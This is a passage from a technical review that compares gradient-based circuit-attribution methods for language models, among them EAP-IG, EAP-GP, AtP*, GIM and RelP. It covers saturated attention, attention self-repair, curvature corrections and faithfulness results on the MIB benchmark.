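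EAP-GP improved little on EAP-IG for gender bias or greater-than. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on direct associations rather than several steps of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that EAP-IG already scored above 90 percent on both. The greater-than results are also inconsistent. The table above has EAP-IG slightly ahead, but a separate comparison at the same sparsity gives EAP-GP 99.8 percent and EAP-IG 97.6 percent.

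In the larger GPT-2 XL, EAP-GP's advantage on indirect object identification never exceeded 2.6 points. On hypernymy, EAP-GP led by 14 points in the smallest circuits and by 3 in the largest. Zhang and colleagues also compared the GPT-2 Small circuits with ones that researchers had worked out by hand. EAP-GP recovered more of the greater-than circuit than the other methods did, but about the same amount of the indirect object identification circuit.

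On indirect object identification, EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP. *CircuitKIT* estimates that EAP-GP needs roughly twice the computation of EAP-IG, because each new point requires an extra forward and backward pass to find the direction of the step, but the measured time was nearly five times as long. EAP-IG could take more than 20 steps in the same time, though extra steps had not improved its circuits on this task. Zhang and colleagues used only logit and probability differences, not the KL divergence that had removed most of EAP-IG's shortfall, so their results don't show whether EAP-GP would still improve on EAP-IG with the better metric.

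EAP-GP did much worse than EAP-IG in an independent test. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* includes a small pilot on two further-trained versions of GPT-2 Small. On indirect object identification, the areas under the faithfulness curves were −0.97 and −0.70 for EAP-GP, compared with 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG. A negative area means that the circuits generally did worse than the model does on the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG also did better on greater-than, and with both ways of building a circuit from the scores. A reversal this large suggests that EAP-GP is sensitive to its implementation or to the model. *CircuitKIT* nevertheless lists EAP-GP among its stable methods, which its developers have tested on four families of language models.

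### What a fixed step does to the score

EAP-GP's steps are always one unit long, so the path may stop before it reaches the corrupted input or go past it. Raising m makes the path longer, whereas in ordinary IG it makes the steps finer.

The two-token head shows the consequences. Let the gap between the attention scores be 8.5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let the output be the attention weight, whose true change is 0.4998. Suppose that the path moves the gap itself. A single number can't follow a curve, so any error comes from the fixed steps:

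| m | Gap where the path ends | Change in weight between the start and end of the path | EAP-GP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.377 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.377 | 0.824 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.377 | 1.411 |

With five steps, the path stops while the head is still saturated. After eight steps it can't get any closer to 0, so it jumps back and forth between 0.5 and −0.5. In a true path integral, these movements cancel. EAP-GP instead adds another steep gradient to the average at every step, and the score climbs to nearly three times the true change.

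This may help explain why EAP-GP's circuits sometimes got worse beyond five steps. Zhang and colleagues tested between 3 and 20 steps and found that four or five were enough. They attribute the decline partly to the gradient's length shrinking near the corrupted input, so that dividing by it makes the steps grow. But the division gives every step a length of 1, so the more likely problem is that the steps don't shrink as the path approaches its target. They also suggest that ranking edges by absolute score admits some that harm performance, which applies to EAP-IG as well.

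### What a curved path does to completeness

Smaller steps would prevent the overshooting, but EAP-GP would still multiply the average gradient by the total difference between the clean and corrupted values, as EAP-IG does. Zhuo and Ge avoid this error by multiplying each gradient by the change in value at that point on the path, as conductance does.

In the earlier example, the query is 2 and the key is 4 in the clean run, and both are 0 in the corrupted run. If EAP-GP's path starts from the clean values and takes very small steps, the query at first falls twice as fast as the key. The path ends when the query reaches 0, because the attention score is then 0 and the output matches that of the corrupted run. The key is still 3.46 at that point, so the path ends without reaching the corrupted activations.

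| Path and scoring rule | Query | Key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path, ordinary IG | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Curved path, each gradient times the actual movement | 0.490 | 0.009 | 0.500 |
| Curved path, average gradient times the total difference | 0.474 | 0.103 | 0.577 |

The last row uses EAP-GP's rule, and its total is 15 percent too high. The key's score of 0.103 partly reflects a move from 4 to 0, although the key moved only from 4 to 3.46.

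EAP-IG at least keeps completeness for the edges that leave the embedding layer. EAP-GP loses it there too, so the sum of those scores no longer shows whether m is large enough. EAP-GP could still find better circuits, because they depend only on the ranking. But its successes are evidence that its ranking works on some models and tasks, not that it computes a more accurate integral.

### Two tokens with the same information

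No choice of points can help if the output stays the same along the entire path. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention head with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) on three tokens whose values are (1, 1, 0), which gives an output of 1. If we lower the first token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

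Scores of (8, 8, 0) produce almost exactly these weights. Setting scores to 0 has the following effects:

| Scores set to 0 | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| First only | 0.0003, 0.9993, 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| Both | 0.3333, 0.3333, 0.3333 | 0.6667 |

Patching either score alone changes the output by less than 0.0002, while patching both lowers it by 0.333. By completeness, a path that moves only the first score must give that score the same tiny effect as patching it, regardless of the number of steps. In the limit where the third token's weight stays at zero, the gradient is zero at every point on the path.

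The derivative shows why. If token j has weight wⱼ and value vⱼ, and the output is o, then

∂o/∂sⱼ = wⱼ(vⱼ − o).

A token's score therefore matters only if its value differs from the head's output. When one token has nearly all the weight, the output is close to that token's value, so the derivative with respect to its score is close to zero. The derivative is also close to zero when several tokens with equal values share the weight, even though the softmax itself is not saturated. With two tokens at 0.5, the weights are as sensitive to the scores as they can be, and lowering the first score by 1 changes them to 0.27 and 0.73. The output doesn't change because the two changes cancel.

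### Moving both scores together

IG does capture the effect if the path moves both scores. If they rise together from 0 to 8, their attributions sum to 0.333 by completeness, and each is 0.167 by symmetry. Most of the effect comes from the start of the path, where the third token still has substantial weight. A single gradient at the clean end would attribute only 0.0007 to each score.

Whether both scores change depends on the method's path. EAP-IG blends whole prompts, so it can give both tokens credit if the corrupted prompt alters both scores. If the text mentions a fact twice and the corrupted prompt changes only one mention, the other mention can keep the output the same along the whole path. Choosing a corrupted prompt that changes every copy of the information avoids this problem.

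Self-attention attribution avoids the problem differently. It scales the attention weights after the softmax, so the softmax can't shift weight from one token to the other, and each weight gets a score of about 0.5. This correctly shows that both values contribute, but not why the head attended to them.

Explaining one attention weight at a time, as ACC++ does, can be misleading here because raising one token's score lowers the other's weight. Suppose two upstream components each supply a score of 8, one to the first token and the other to the second. Starting from uniform attention, IG gives them 1.98 and −1.82 for their effects on the first token's weight. The second component appears to work against the first, although both keep attention away from the third token. If we explain the sum of the two weights instead, each component gets 0.167. We should therefore explain the summed weight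 of tokens whose values have the same effect.

### How common is attention self-repair?

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They selected cases where at least two tokens contributed substantially to the output through the same head. They then ablated the two largest attention scores, both jointly and separately, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking task, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum. They report that self-repair is common across the models they tested.

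This is good evidence that redundancy often hides the importance of attention scores when several tokens contribute. It doesn't show what share of all heads is affected, because the team examined only cases that met this condition. They also estimated each effect from the change in the head's weights, holding fixed the slopes that link those weights to the output. This isolated the softmax by keeping later components from compensating, but they did not measure the final change in the model's output.

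They argue that both scores deserve credit, using the philosopher Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either bullet would have killed him, both soldiers are responsible, even though removing one bullet would not have saved him. They would not credit a component that starts to contribute only after another is ablated. They apply this view in their own method, GIM, which modifies the gradient instead of the path.

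Zero is still the right attribution for predicting what happens when one score changes and everything else stays the same. But it is misleading for building a circuit, because the test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. If both scores get zero, the circuit omits both, and the behaviour disappears. Crediting both might add one unnecessary connection, which is a much less serious mistake.

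## Methods that correct the gradient without a path

GIM is one of several methods that compute derivatives at the clean run and correct them there. Some recompute one operation exactly, some change the rules of the backward pass, and some add second derivatives. Most take a few passes through the model, while a ten-point path takes ten forward and ten backward passes. However, each method corrects only certain kinds of error.

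### An exact softmax for patched queries and keys

Attribution patching uses a gradient for everything between a query and the output. AtP\*, from Kramár and colleagues, calculates the first step exactly. It combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, reruns the softmax, and multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight:

estimated effect = Σⱼ (wⱼ,clean − wⱼ,patched) · ∂M/∂wⱼ

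In the two-token example, the metric is the first token's weight, so its gradient is 1 with respect to that weight and 0 with respect to the other. The estimate equals the true effect, 0.9997 − 0.5 = 0.4997. It is also exact when both ends of the path are flat, and there is no step count to choose.

Keys need a little more work, because one key affects every query that can attend to its token. But patching a key changes only one score per query. If that score changes by d, its weight goes from w to

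w·exp(d) / (1 − w + w·exp(d)),

and the other weights all change by a common factor. A naive implementation takes computation proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square, and the repair for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other half of AtP\* deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes all the scores each time, and averages their absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer, so in a 32-layer model it needs more than three times as many backward passes as ten-point EAP-IG. Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each effect.

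AtP\* corrects only the softmax that a query or key enters directly. Suppose an early head's output determines the query of a later, saturated head. AtP\* can score the later head's query correctly, but it scores the early head's output with an ordinary gradient, which is close to zero. IG recomputes every later softmax at each point on the path, so it can credit both. AtP\* also uses a gradient for everything after the attention weights. If the metric is a probability close to 1, that gradient is nearly zero too, so a difference in logits is a safer metric.

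### A softer softmax in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues designed GIM (gradient interaction modifications) for attention self-repair, where the softmax shifts weight to another token that carries the same information. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass follows three new rules:

- It computes the softmax gradient at a temperature of 2, which means halving the attention scores before applying the softmax.
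- It treats the scale factor in each normalization layer as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two branches of a gated feed-forward block.

The halving rule matches IG for the product xy with a baseline of zero. The gradient times the change from the baseline gives xy to each variable, so the scores add up to twice the output. Halving the gradient gives each variable half of xy, the same score as IG, without a path.

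The higher temperature makes a saturated head look less saturated. With a gap of 8 between two scores, the backward pass uses the slope for a gap of 4. This slope is 0.0177, about 53 times the original, and raises the estimated effect from 0.0027 to 0.14. (The estimate is 0.07 if the gradient includes the factor of 1/2 from dividing the scores by the temperature.) The true effect is 0.50, so the estimate is still too low, but the effect is much less likely to be missed in a ranking. The problem returns at larger gaps. With a gap of 16, the backward pass uses the slope for a gap of 8, and the estimate falls to 0.005.

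The same rule helps with redundant tokens. In the earlier example with scores of (8, 8, 0), the first two tokens had the same value, and a single gradient gave each of their scores an attribution of 0.0007. At a temperature of 2, the third token's weight rises from 0.0002 to 0.009, so the two large terms cancel less completely and each attribution rises to 0.036. IG gives each 0.167, but only if the path moves both scores. GIM's attribution for one token does not depend on whether the other changes, which is useful when the corrupted prompt alters only one of two mentions of a fact.

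Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They compared it with IG inside each model by scoring the representations in each layer, replacing them with the layer's average in order of score, and measuring how the output changed. In Llama-3.2 1B, GIM did significantly better in early layers, while IG did slightly better in middle and late layers. The results were similar in the other models. The gradient passes back through more softmaxes and normalization layers to reach an early layer, which may be why correcting them helps most there.

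GIM's lead was larger when the methods scored input words. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the test removed the highest-scoring words and measured the average relative fall in the output. The fall was larger for GIM than for IG in all seven models, at 0.69 against 0.20 in Llama-3.2 1B and 0.59 against 0.51 in Gemma-2 2B.

These results are less conclusive about why GIM works. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature using Gemma-2 2B and two of the six datasets in the evaluation. They acknowledge they can't attribute the improvement to self-repair, since changing the temperature also alters the gradient in other ways. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the temperature rule sometimes made the scores worse. The comparison with AtP\* is also doubtful, because Edin and colleagues describe AtP\* as ignoring the softmax's normalization, but Kramár and colleagues' formula recomputes the whole softmax.

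GIM is a poor choice for predicting the effect of patching one head. Zhang and Wang compared each method's top-ranked heads with those from activation patching, and GIM did worse than a single gradient in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap among the top five heads was 46.2 percent for the single gradient and 24.4 percent for GIM. This is partly by design, since GIM credits components that appear dispensable when patched one at a time. The halving rule may contribute, because a head whose influence passes through many products loses more credit than one that acts directly. However, in a smaller test by Zhang and Wang on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4 to 2.6 percent.

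### Holding the attention weights constant

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, go further and remove most of the nonlinear operations from the backward pass. Their method multiplies the change in an activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that distributes a network's output backwards with a separate rule for each type of operation:

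| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Normalization | Hold the scale factor constant |
| Activation function of the form x·g(x) | Hold g(x) constant |
| Product of two branches | Halve the gradient |

RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. The altered network is linear apart from the products, so its gradient would be the same at every point on a path, and integrating along the path would not change it. Arora and colleagues show that with a zero baseline RelP's scores are complete, as IG scores are.

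RelP takes its constants from the clean run, so it can still misestimate the effect of a large change in input. Take a neuron with the activation function x·σ(x), whose input is −4 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run. Its output is 1.83 lower in the clean run, but RelP estimates a difference of only 0.11 because it holds σ(x) at its clean-run value, σ(−4) = 0.018. An ordinary gradient gets the sign of the difference wrong.

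Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on indirect object identification in eight models. RelP's scores matched the effects of activation patching better than attribution patching's scores did, especially for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation for feed-forward outputs was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. The improvement for attention outputs was smaller.

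They then repeated Marks and colleagues' subject–verb agreement experiment on Pythia-70M, using the same autoencoders. RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step IG. Without the error nodes for attention and feed-forward outputs, RelP's feature circuits were more faithful than IG's. Its neuron circuits were also more faithful than IG's.

Arora and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 to test it. RelP beat ten-step IG for almost every kind of component, with a tenth of the backward passes. The exception was autoencoder features in the residual stream, where RelP brought no improvement. About 200 feed-forward neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness.

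RelP also found more faithful edges between neurons than ten-step IG with blended inputs. The best version of RelP stopped gradients from passing through intermediate feed-forward blocks, so each score covered only the direct effect of one neuron on another. It did better than RelP without this change, so part of its lead over IG may come from excluding indirect effects.

These results don't explain why a head attended where it did. If the attention weights are held constant, the score that produced a weight has zero gradient. In the two-token example, RelP gives that score no credit whether the gap is 8 or 0.1, while a single gradient is at least accurate for a head that isn't saturated. RelP also gives no credit to any component that acts only by directing attention. In GPT-2 Small, for example, four earlier heads help the layer 9 head find the correct name by marking the second item in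 a parallel pair, and RelP would give them no credit for this.

This weakness is probably hard to see in subject–verb agreement, because changing "parent" to "parents" changes the information that heads carry but may hardly change where they attend. Other interventions act largely through attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* measures this by freezing all later attention patterns and recording how much of an intervention's effect disappears. It studied directions trained to change a model's answer, which often had larger effects than replacing the whole activation. Inside the network, most of this extra effect came through attention weights. Ordinary components may depend less on attention weights, but the result shows how much of an effect can disappear when attention is held constant.

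### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the true gradient and add the next term of the Taylor series. Let δ be the corrupted activation minus the clean one. The estimated change in M is then

∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each slope changes as the activation moves. H is far too large to compute in full, but the formula needs only the vector Hδ. One more backward pass, applied to the number ∇M · δ, gives this vector. On the models they timed, the correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

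In GPT-2 Small, the correction partly fixed an underestimate of the effect of a layer 4 head that detects repeated names. Patching this head changes the metric by 0.765, the seventh-largest effect of any head. The estimate from a single gradient was 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The corrected estimate was 0.404, which ranked it 12th.

The curvature term can't correct the gradient for a head whose own attention score is deep in the flat region. When the gap s is 8, the sigmoid's slope is 0.000335 and its second derivative is −0.000335. Patching s to 0 gives δ = −8, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.0027 and the curvature term adds 0.0107. The total is 0.013, while the true fall is 0.4997. Both derivatives describe the curve around s = 8 and contain little information about the steep part near 0.

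For large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into K equal parts and apply the correction at the start of each:

The sum is Σₖ [ ∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ / (2K²) ], where aₖ = a_clean + (k/K)δ and k runs from 0 to K − 1.

With K = 5, the multi-step correction gives an estimate of 0.476 for the saturated head and takes ten backward passes. A right-hand IG sum with ten gradients gives 0.40, but a midpoint sum with five gives 0.4996. The multi-step correction is also a path method, because it samples the same straight line as IG and uses second derivatives to estimate the same integral.

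On the five heads with the largest true effects, the errors were as follows, again as a percentage of the range of effects:

| Model and task | One gradient | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | IG, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object identification | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object identification | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
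| Pythia-410M, indirect object identification | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object identification | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |

A single correction more than doubled the error on indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, where the changes in activation were too large for a Taylor series around the clean run. Applying the correction in five steps fixed this. The five-step correction and ten-point IG both take ten backward passes per head. Across nine tasks, they tied on seven and the correction won by small margins on two.

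The two methods also leave almost the same error on factual recall in Pythia-410M. They approximate the same integral numerically in different ways, so both are unlikely to be too coarse. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that something other than the step count causes the error, such as a mismatch between the path and the patch used to measure the true effects.

### What the correction really costs

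On models with at least 8 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang report that the one-step correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with about 25 GPU-days for head-by-head IG. They say the correction is faster because one product Hδ can cover all the heads, and each head's correction then comes from its own coordinates.

But combining the heads changes what the correction measures. If δ covers every head, head i's part of Hδ is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes its interactions with all the others. Suppose the metric is a query times a key, with clean values of 2 and 4 and corrupted values of 0. Patching either one alone lowers the metric by 8, and the ordinary gradient predicts this exactly. The combined correction subtracts ½ × 2 × 4 = 4 from each estimate, leaving 4 and 4. IG gives the same scores when the query and key move together. The agreement is exact for any quadratic metric,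 so the combined correction is a low-compute approximation to IG on a shared path, not to patching each component separately.

Estimating separate effects requires a separate product for each component. Each product takes one forward and two backward passes, while patching the component directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect.

The curvature is more useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

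R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|),

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. For the saturated head, R is 4, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. It stays high at any depth of saturation, because the slope and the curvature shrink together. In Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It was a blunt filter, since it flagged 40 percent of all components and only 36 percent of those were real failures.

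### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the patch, while Kramár and colleagues (AtP\*) and Edin and colleagues (GIM) emphasize the softmax. They disagree partly because they tested different activations. Kramár and colleagues patched queries and keys, and Edin and colleagues changed attention scores, all of which come before the softmax. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, which come after it. They also tested AtP\* on head outputs, so their test couldn't show the benefit of a repair designed for queries and keys.

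They also describe AtP\* and GIM as correcting only local curvature. This is accurate for AtP\*'s softmax correction, but GIM changes the gradient in every softmax and normalization layer that the backward pass crosses, so it also corrects the gradient through the downstream network.

Zhang and Wang's results for feed-forward neurons are a better test of their claim, and they are evidence against it. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2 percent for neurons patched before their activation function and 4.3 percent for neurons patched after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4 and 6.2 percent. Within each model, the downstream network is the same whether neurons are patched before or after activation, so the large difference suggests that much of the error came from the neuron's own nonlinearity.

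Their main evidence against local causes was that the curvature of the whole network was nearly uncorrelated with the curvature of a neuron's activation function. But the comparison leaves out a factor. If z is the neuron's input and h = f(z) its output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = f″(z) · dM/dh + f′(z)² · d²M/dh².

The first term, f″(z) times the slope dM/dh, comes from the activation function. Zhang and Wang compared the left-hand side with f″(z) alone. Because dM/dh differs from neuron to neuron, the correlation could be low even if the first term accounted for nearly all of the curvature.

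### Learning from a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), also from Zhang and Wang, with Zheng, corrects the estimates by measuring some of their errors. On a single prompt, the errors for different components often share the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for the components it hasn't patched. It uses the rest of its allotted patches on the components with the largest estimated effects.

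The main experiments used 256 patches per layer, 64 of them for the sample. In Gemma-2-9B, a layer has 14,336 neurons. Compared with spending the same running time on patching only the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent across three tasks. The results for factual recall show how the method compares with curvature corrections and IG:

| Method | Total error as a share of total effect | Seconds per layer |
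|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Patch the neurons with the largest estimates | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| Patch 256 neurons and correct the rest | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| One-step curvature correction on 256 neurons | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five-step curvature correction on 256 neurons | 1.76% | 169 |
| Eight-point IG on 256 neurons | 1.76% | 147 |
| Patch every neuron | 0 | 53 |

On all three tasks, eight-point IG on 256 neurons, with a separate path for each neuron, took longer than exact patching of all 14,336. Its accuracy suffered because the other 14,080 neurons kept their original estimates, which is also why using eight points instead of four made no difference.

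The method handles saturated attention poorly. A median shift corrects the estimate for a typical component, but a component missed through saturation is an extreme case. The remaining patches go to components with large estimates. A missed component has a small estimate, so the method patches it only if the random sample includes it.

A version for many prompts learns the average error of each attention head's estimate from 50 calibration prompts. On factual recall, it lowered the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75 to 79 percent in two Qwen models, but on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised that error by 52 percent. It too chooses which heads to measure by the size of their estimates, and on factual recall it measured only 13 to 18 percent of them. A head with consistently low estimates may therefore never get a correction.

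### When to do without a path

If the components are few enough to patch directly, as heads usually are, none of these approximations is necessary.

For queries and keys, AtP\*'s softmax repair is better than integrating gradients along a path. It is exact where saturation causes the largest errors, and it takes less than two extra forward passes. Finding which earlier components produced a query or key still requires a method that divides up the attention weight, such as ACC++.

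RelP works well for finding neurons or features that carry information, particularly in large models and when heads attend to the same places in both prompts. On a task where the model has to find the right word to copy, it makes sense to run EAP-IG as well as RelP. A component that scores highly with EAP-IG and close to zero with RelP may work by directing attention. Activation patching with the later attention weights frozen can confirm this.

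GIM suits prompts that repeat a fact, if the aim is to find everything that contributes rather than to predict the effect of one patch. When accurate effect sizes matter for thousands of neurons, exactly patching a small sample is a better use of compute than running a separate path for each neuron. The reliability score can help decide which estimates to check first, but a saturated component should be patched directly because the curvature correction will still be far too small.

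A path is still preferable when the saturated heads are downstream and have not been identified. EAP-IG accounts for all of them in one set of passes, while AtP\* corrects only the head it patches and RelP leaves the effect out of its scores. IG is also better when the scores for one location must add up to an effect that can be checked with a single patch.

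## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output shows whether the step count was high enough. It doesn't show whether a high-scoring edge is important to the model's output, or whether a set of such edges is the mechanism behind a behaviour. To test this, researchers can check the top-ranked edges with exact patching, measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes, repeat the analysis with different data and settings, and try the method on a model with a known circuit.

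### Patching the top of the ranking

A first check is to patch each of the 50 highest-scoring edges separately, using the same prompts and corrupted values that produced the scores. In GPT-2 Small this takes 50 forward passes per prompt, while patching every edge this way would take 32,491. The check fails if a high-scoring edge has almost no effect, or an effect opposite in sign to its score.

A high-scoring edge that has no effect when patched alone may be redundant. Researchers can check this before discarding the edge by patching it together with other high-scoring edges that might do the same job. If that also changes nothing, the scores were wrong.

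Missed edges are harder to find because they are not near the top of the ranking. If 1 percent of the remaining edges are badly underrated, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them 60 percent of the time, and it takes about 300 patches to have a 95 percent chance of catching one. For saturated attention, it is better to target the heads whose attention weights differ most between the clean and corrupted runs and patch their queries and keys, since Kramár and colleagues found many of the misses there.

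This check needs more than one prompt, because even exact effects vary between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, and for EAP scores it often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, which is about 5 percent of the mean for a typical exact effect and 10 percent or more for a typical EAP score. The average is then precise enough to show that an edge matters, but not to rank two edges whose averages differ by a few percent.

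### Faithfulness across circuit sizes

A circuit's faithfulness depends on how many edges it keeps, so a result at one size can reflect a lucky choice of threshold. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, instead tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. It covers eleven combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and there are four tasks:

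- indirect object identification
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box that the prompt describes as brown
- school science questions from a dataset called ARC, split into an easy and a challenge set

Everything outside the circuit takes its value from a corrupted prompt. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two measures are

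CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits perform the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits' behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If faithfulness were 1.5 at half the circuit sizes and 0.5 at the other half, CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.5. *MIB* builds circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest positive scores and circuits for CMD from those with the highest absolute scores.

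Both measures depend little on how good the small circuits are, because circuits with 20 to 100 percent of the edges make up four fifths of the range. If a method's circuits were worthless up to 1 percent of the edges and perfect from 2 percent upwards, its CMD would be about 0.015, as good as almost any score in the table below. A method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model gets 0.75, about the same as random circuits. The whole faithfulness curve is therefore worth plotting. A method has failed if its curve stays near 0 until the circuit is too large to interpret. A curve that swings up and down as edges are added is also a warning, because it suggests that large positive and negative effects are entering at different circuit sizes.

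These are the CMD scores on the public test set. EAP-IG-inputs blends the two prompts' embeddings, and EAP-IG-activations integrates one layer at a time.

| Task and model | Random | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Indirect object, Gemma | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
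| Indirect object, Llama | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Easy science, Llama | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Challenge science, Llama | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

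The average distances are 0.075 for EAP, 0.068 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.095 for EAP-IG-activations. The small advantage of EAP-IG-inputs over EAP comes entirely from indirect object identification in Qwen. Without that result, EAP averages 0.068 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.073. On the private test set, EAP-IG-inputs is ahead even without the Qwen result, because EAP's distance on easy science questions in Llama rises to 0.20, while that of EAP-IG-inputs is 0.10.

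The benefit is much clearer on CPR. EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP on all eleven combinations, for example by 1.85 to 1.20 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and by 0.99 to 0.55 on arithmetic in Llama. The two measures may differ because of the signs of the scores. On indirect object identification in Qwen, EAP's CPR is 0.26, no better than the 0.28 of random circuits, yet its CMD is far better than random. A single gradient would produce this pattern if it gave many of the right edges large scores but often with the wrong sign.

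The main competitors to EAP-IG-inputs have drawbacks. Uniform gradient sampling trains a mask that switches edges on and off. It matches EAP-IG-inputs on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and comes within 0.01 of it in Qwen, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Qwen is 0.20, and running it on the larger models takes more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has. Information flow routes, which compares vectors without any intervention, has CMDs between 0.22 and 0.83. Scoring individual neurons with IG gives CMDs between 0.18 and 0.67, probably because the benchmark counts a neuron as a share of all its component's outgoing edges, which makes sparse circuits hard to build.

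### The shared task and RelP

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and the strongest entries reused EAP-IG scores.

One team averaged the scores from EAP, both forms of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG-inputs. This raised CPR on indirect object identification from 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 Small and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen. CMD didn't improve for either model on that task, but it improved from 0.08 to 0.04 for Qwen on multiple-choice questions.

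Nikankin and colleagues combined the two selection rules described earlier with a third, which removes edges whose scores change sign when the training prompts are resampled. Their CMD was within 0.01 of EAP-IG-inputs' on eight of nine combinations. On the ninth, multiple choice in Llama, theirs was 0.45 and EAP-IG-inputs' was 0.14. Their CPR was higher on seven of the nine. A third team scored entire paths from input to output. Its CMD on indirect object identification was 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen, not far below random. Differences of 0.01 mean little because the published tables appear to compare private-test scores for the new entries with public-test scores for the older methods.

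Arora and colleagues tested RelP on Llama's five tasks. RelP and EAP both had an average CMD of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.16 for EAP-IG-activations. RelP did best on the challenge science questions, at 0.15, and tied for best on two other tasks. They reported the best-performing of several variants of RelP, which gives RelP a slight advantage.

RelP scored 0.01 on indirect object identification. This is surprising if that variant held the attention weights constant, because it would then give no credit to the components that direct attention in this task. A measure dominated by large circuits could hide the missing credit, because a circuit that keeps a fifth or half of the model may include even edges with poor scores.

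### Changing the data and the settings

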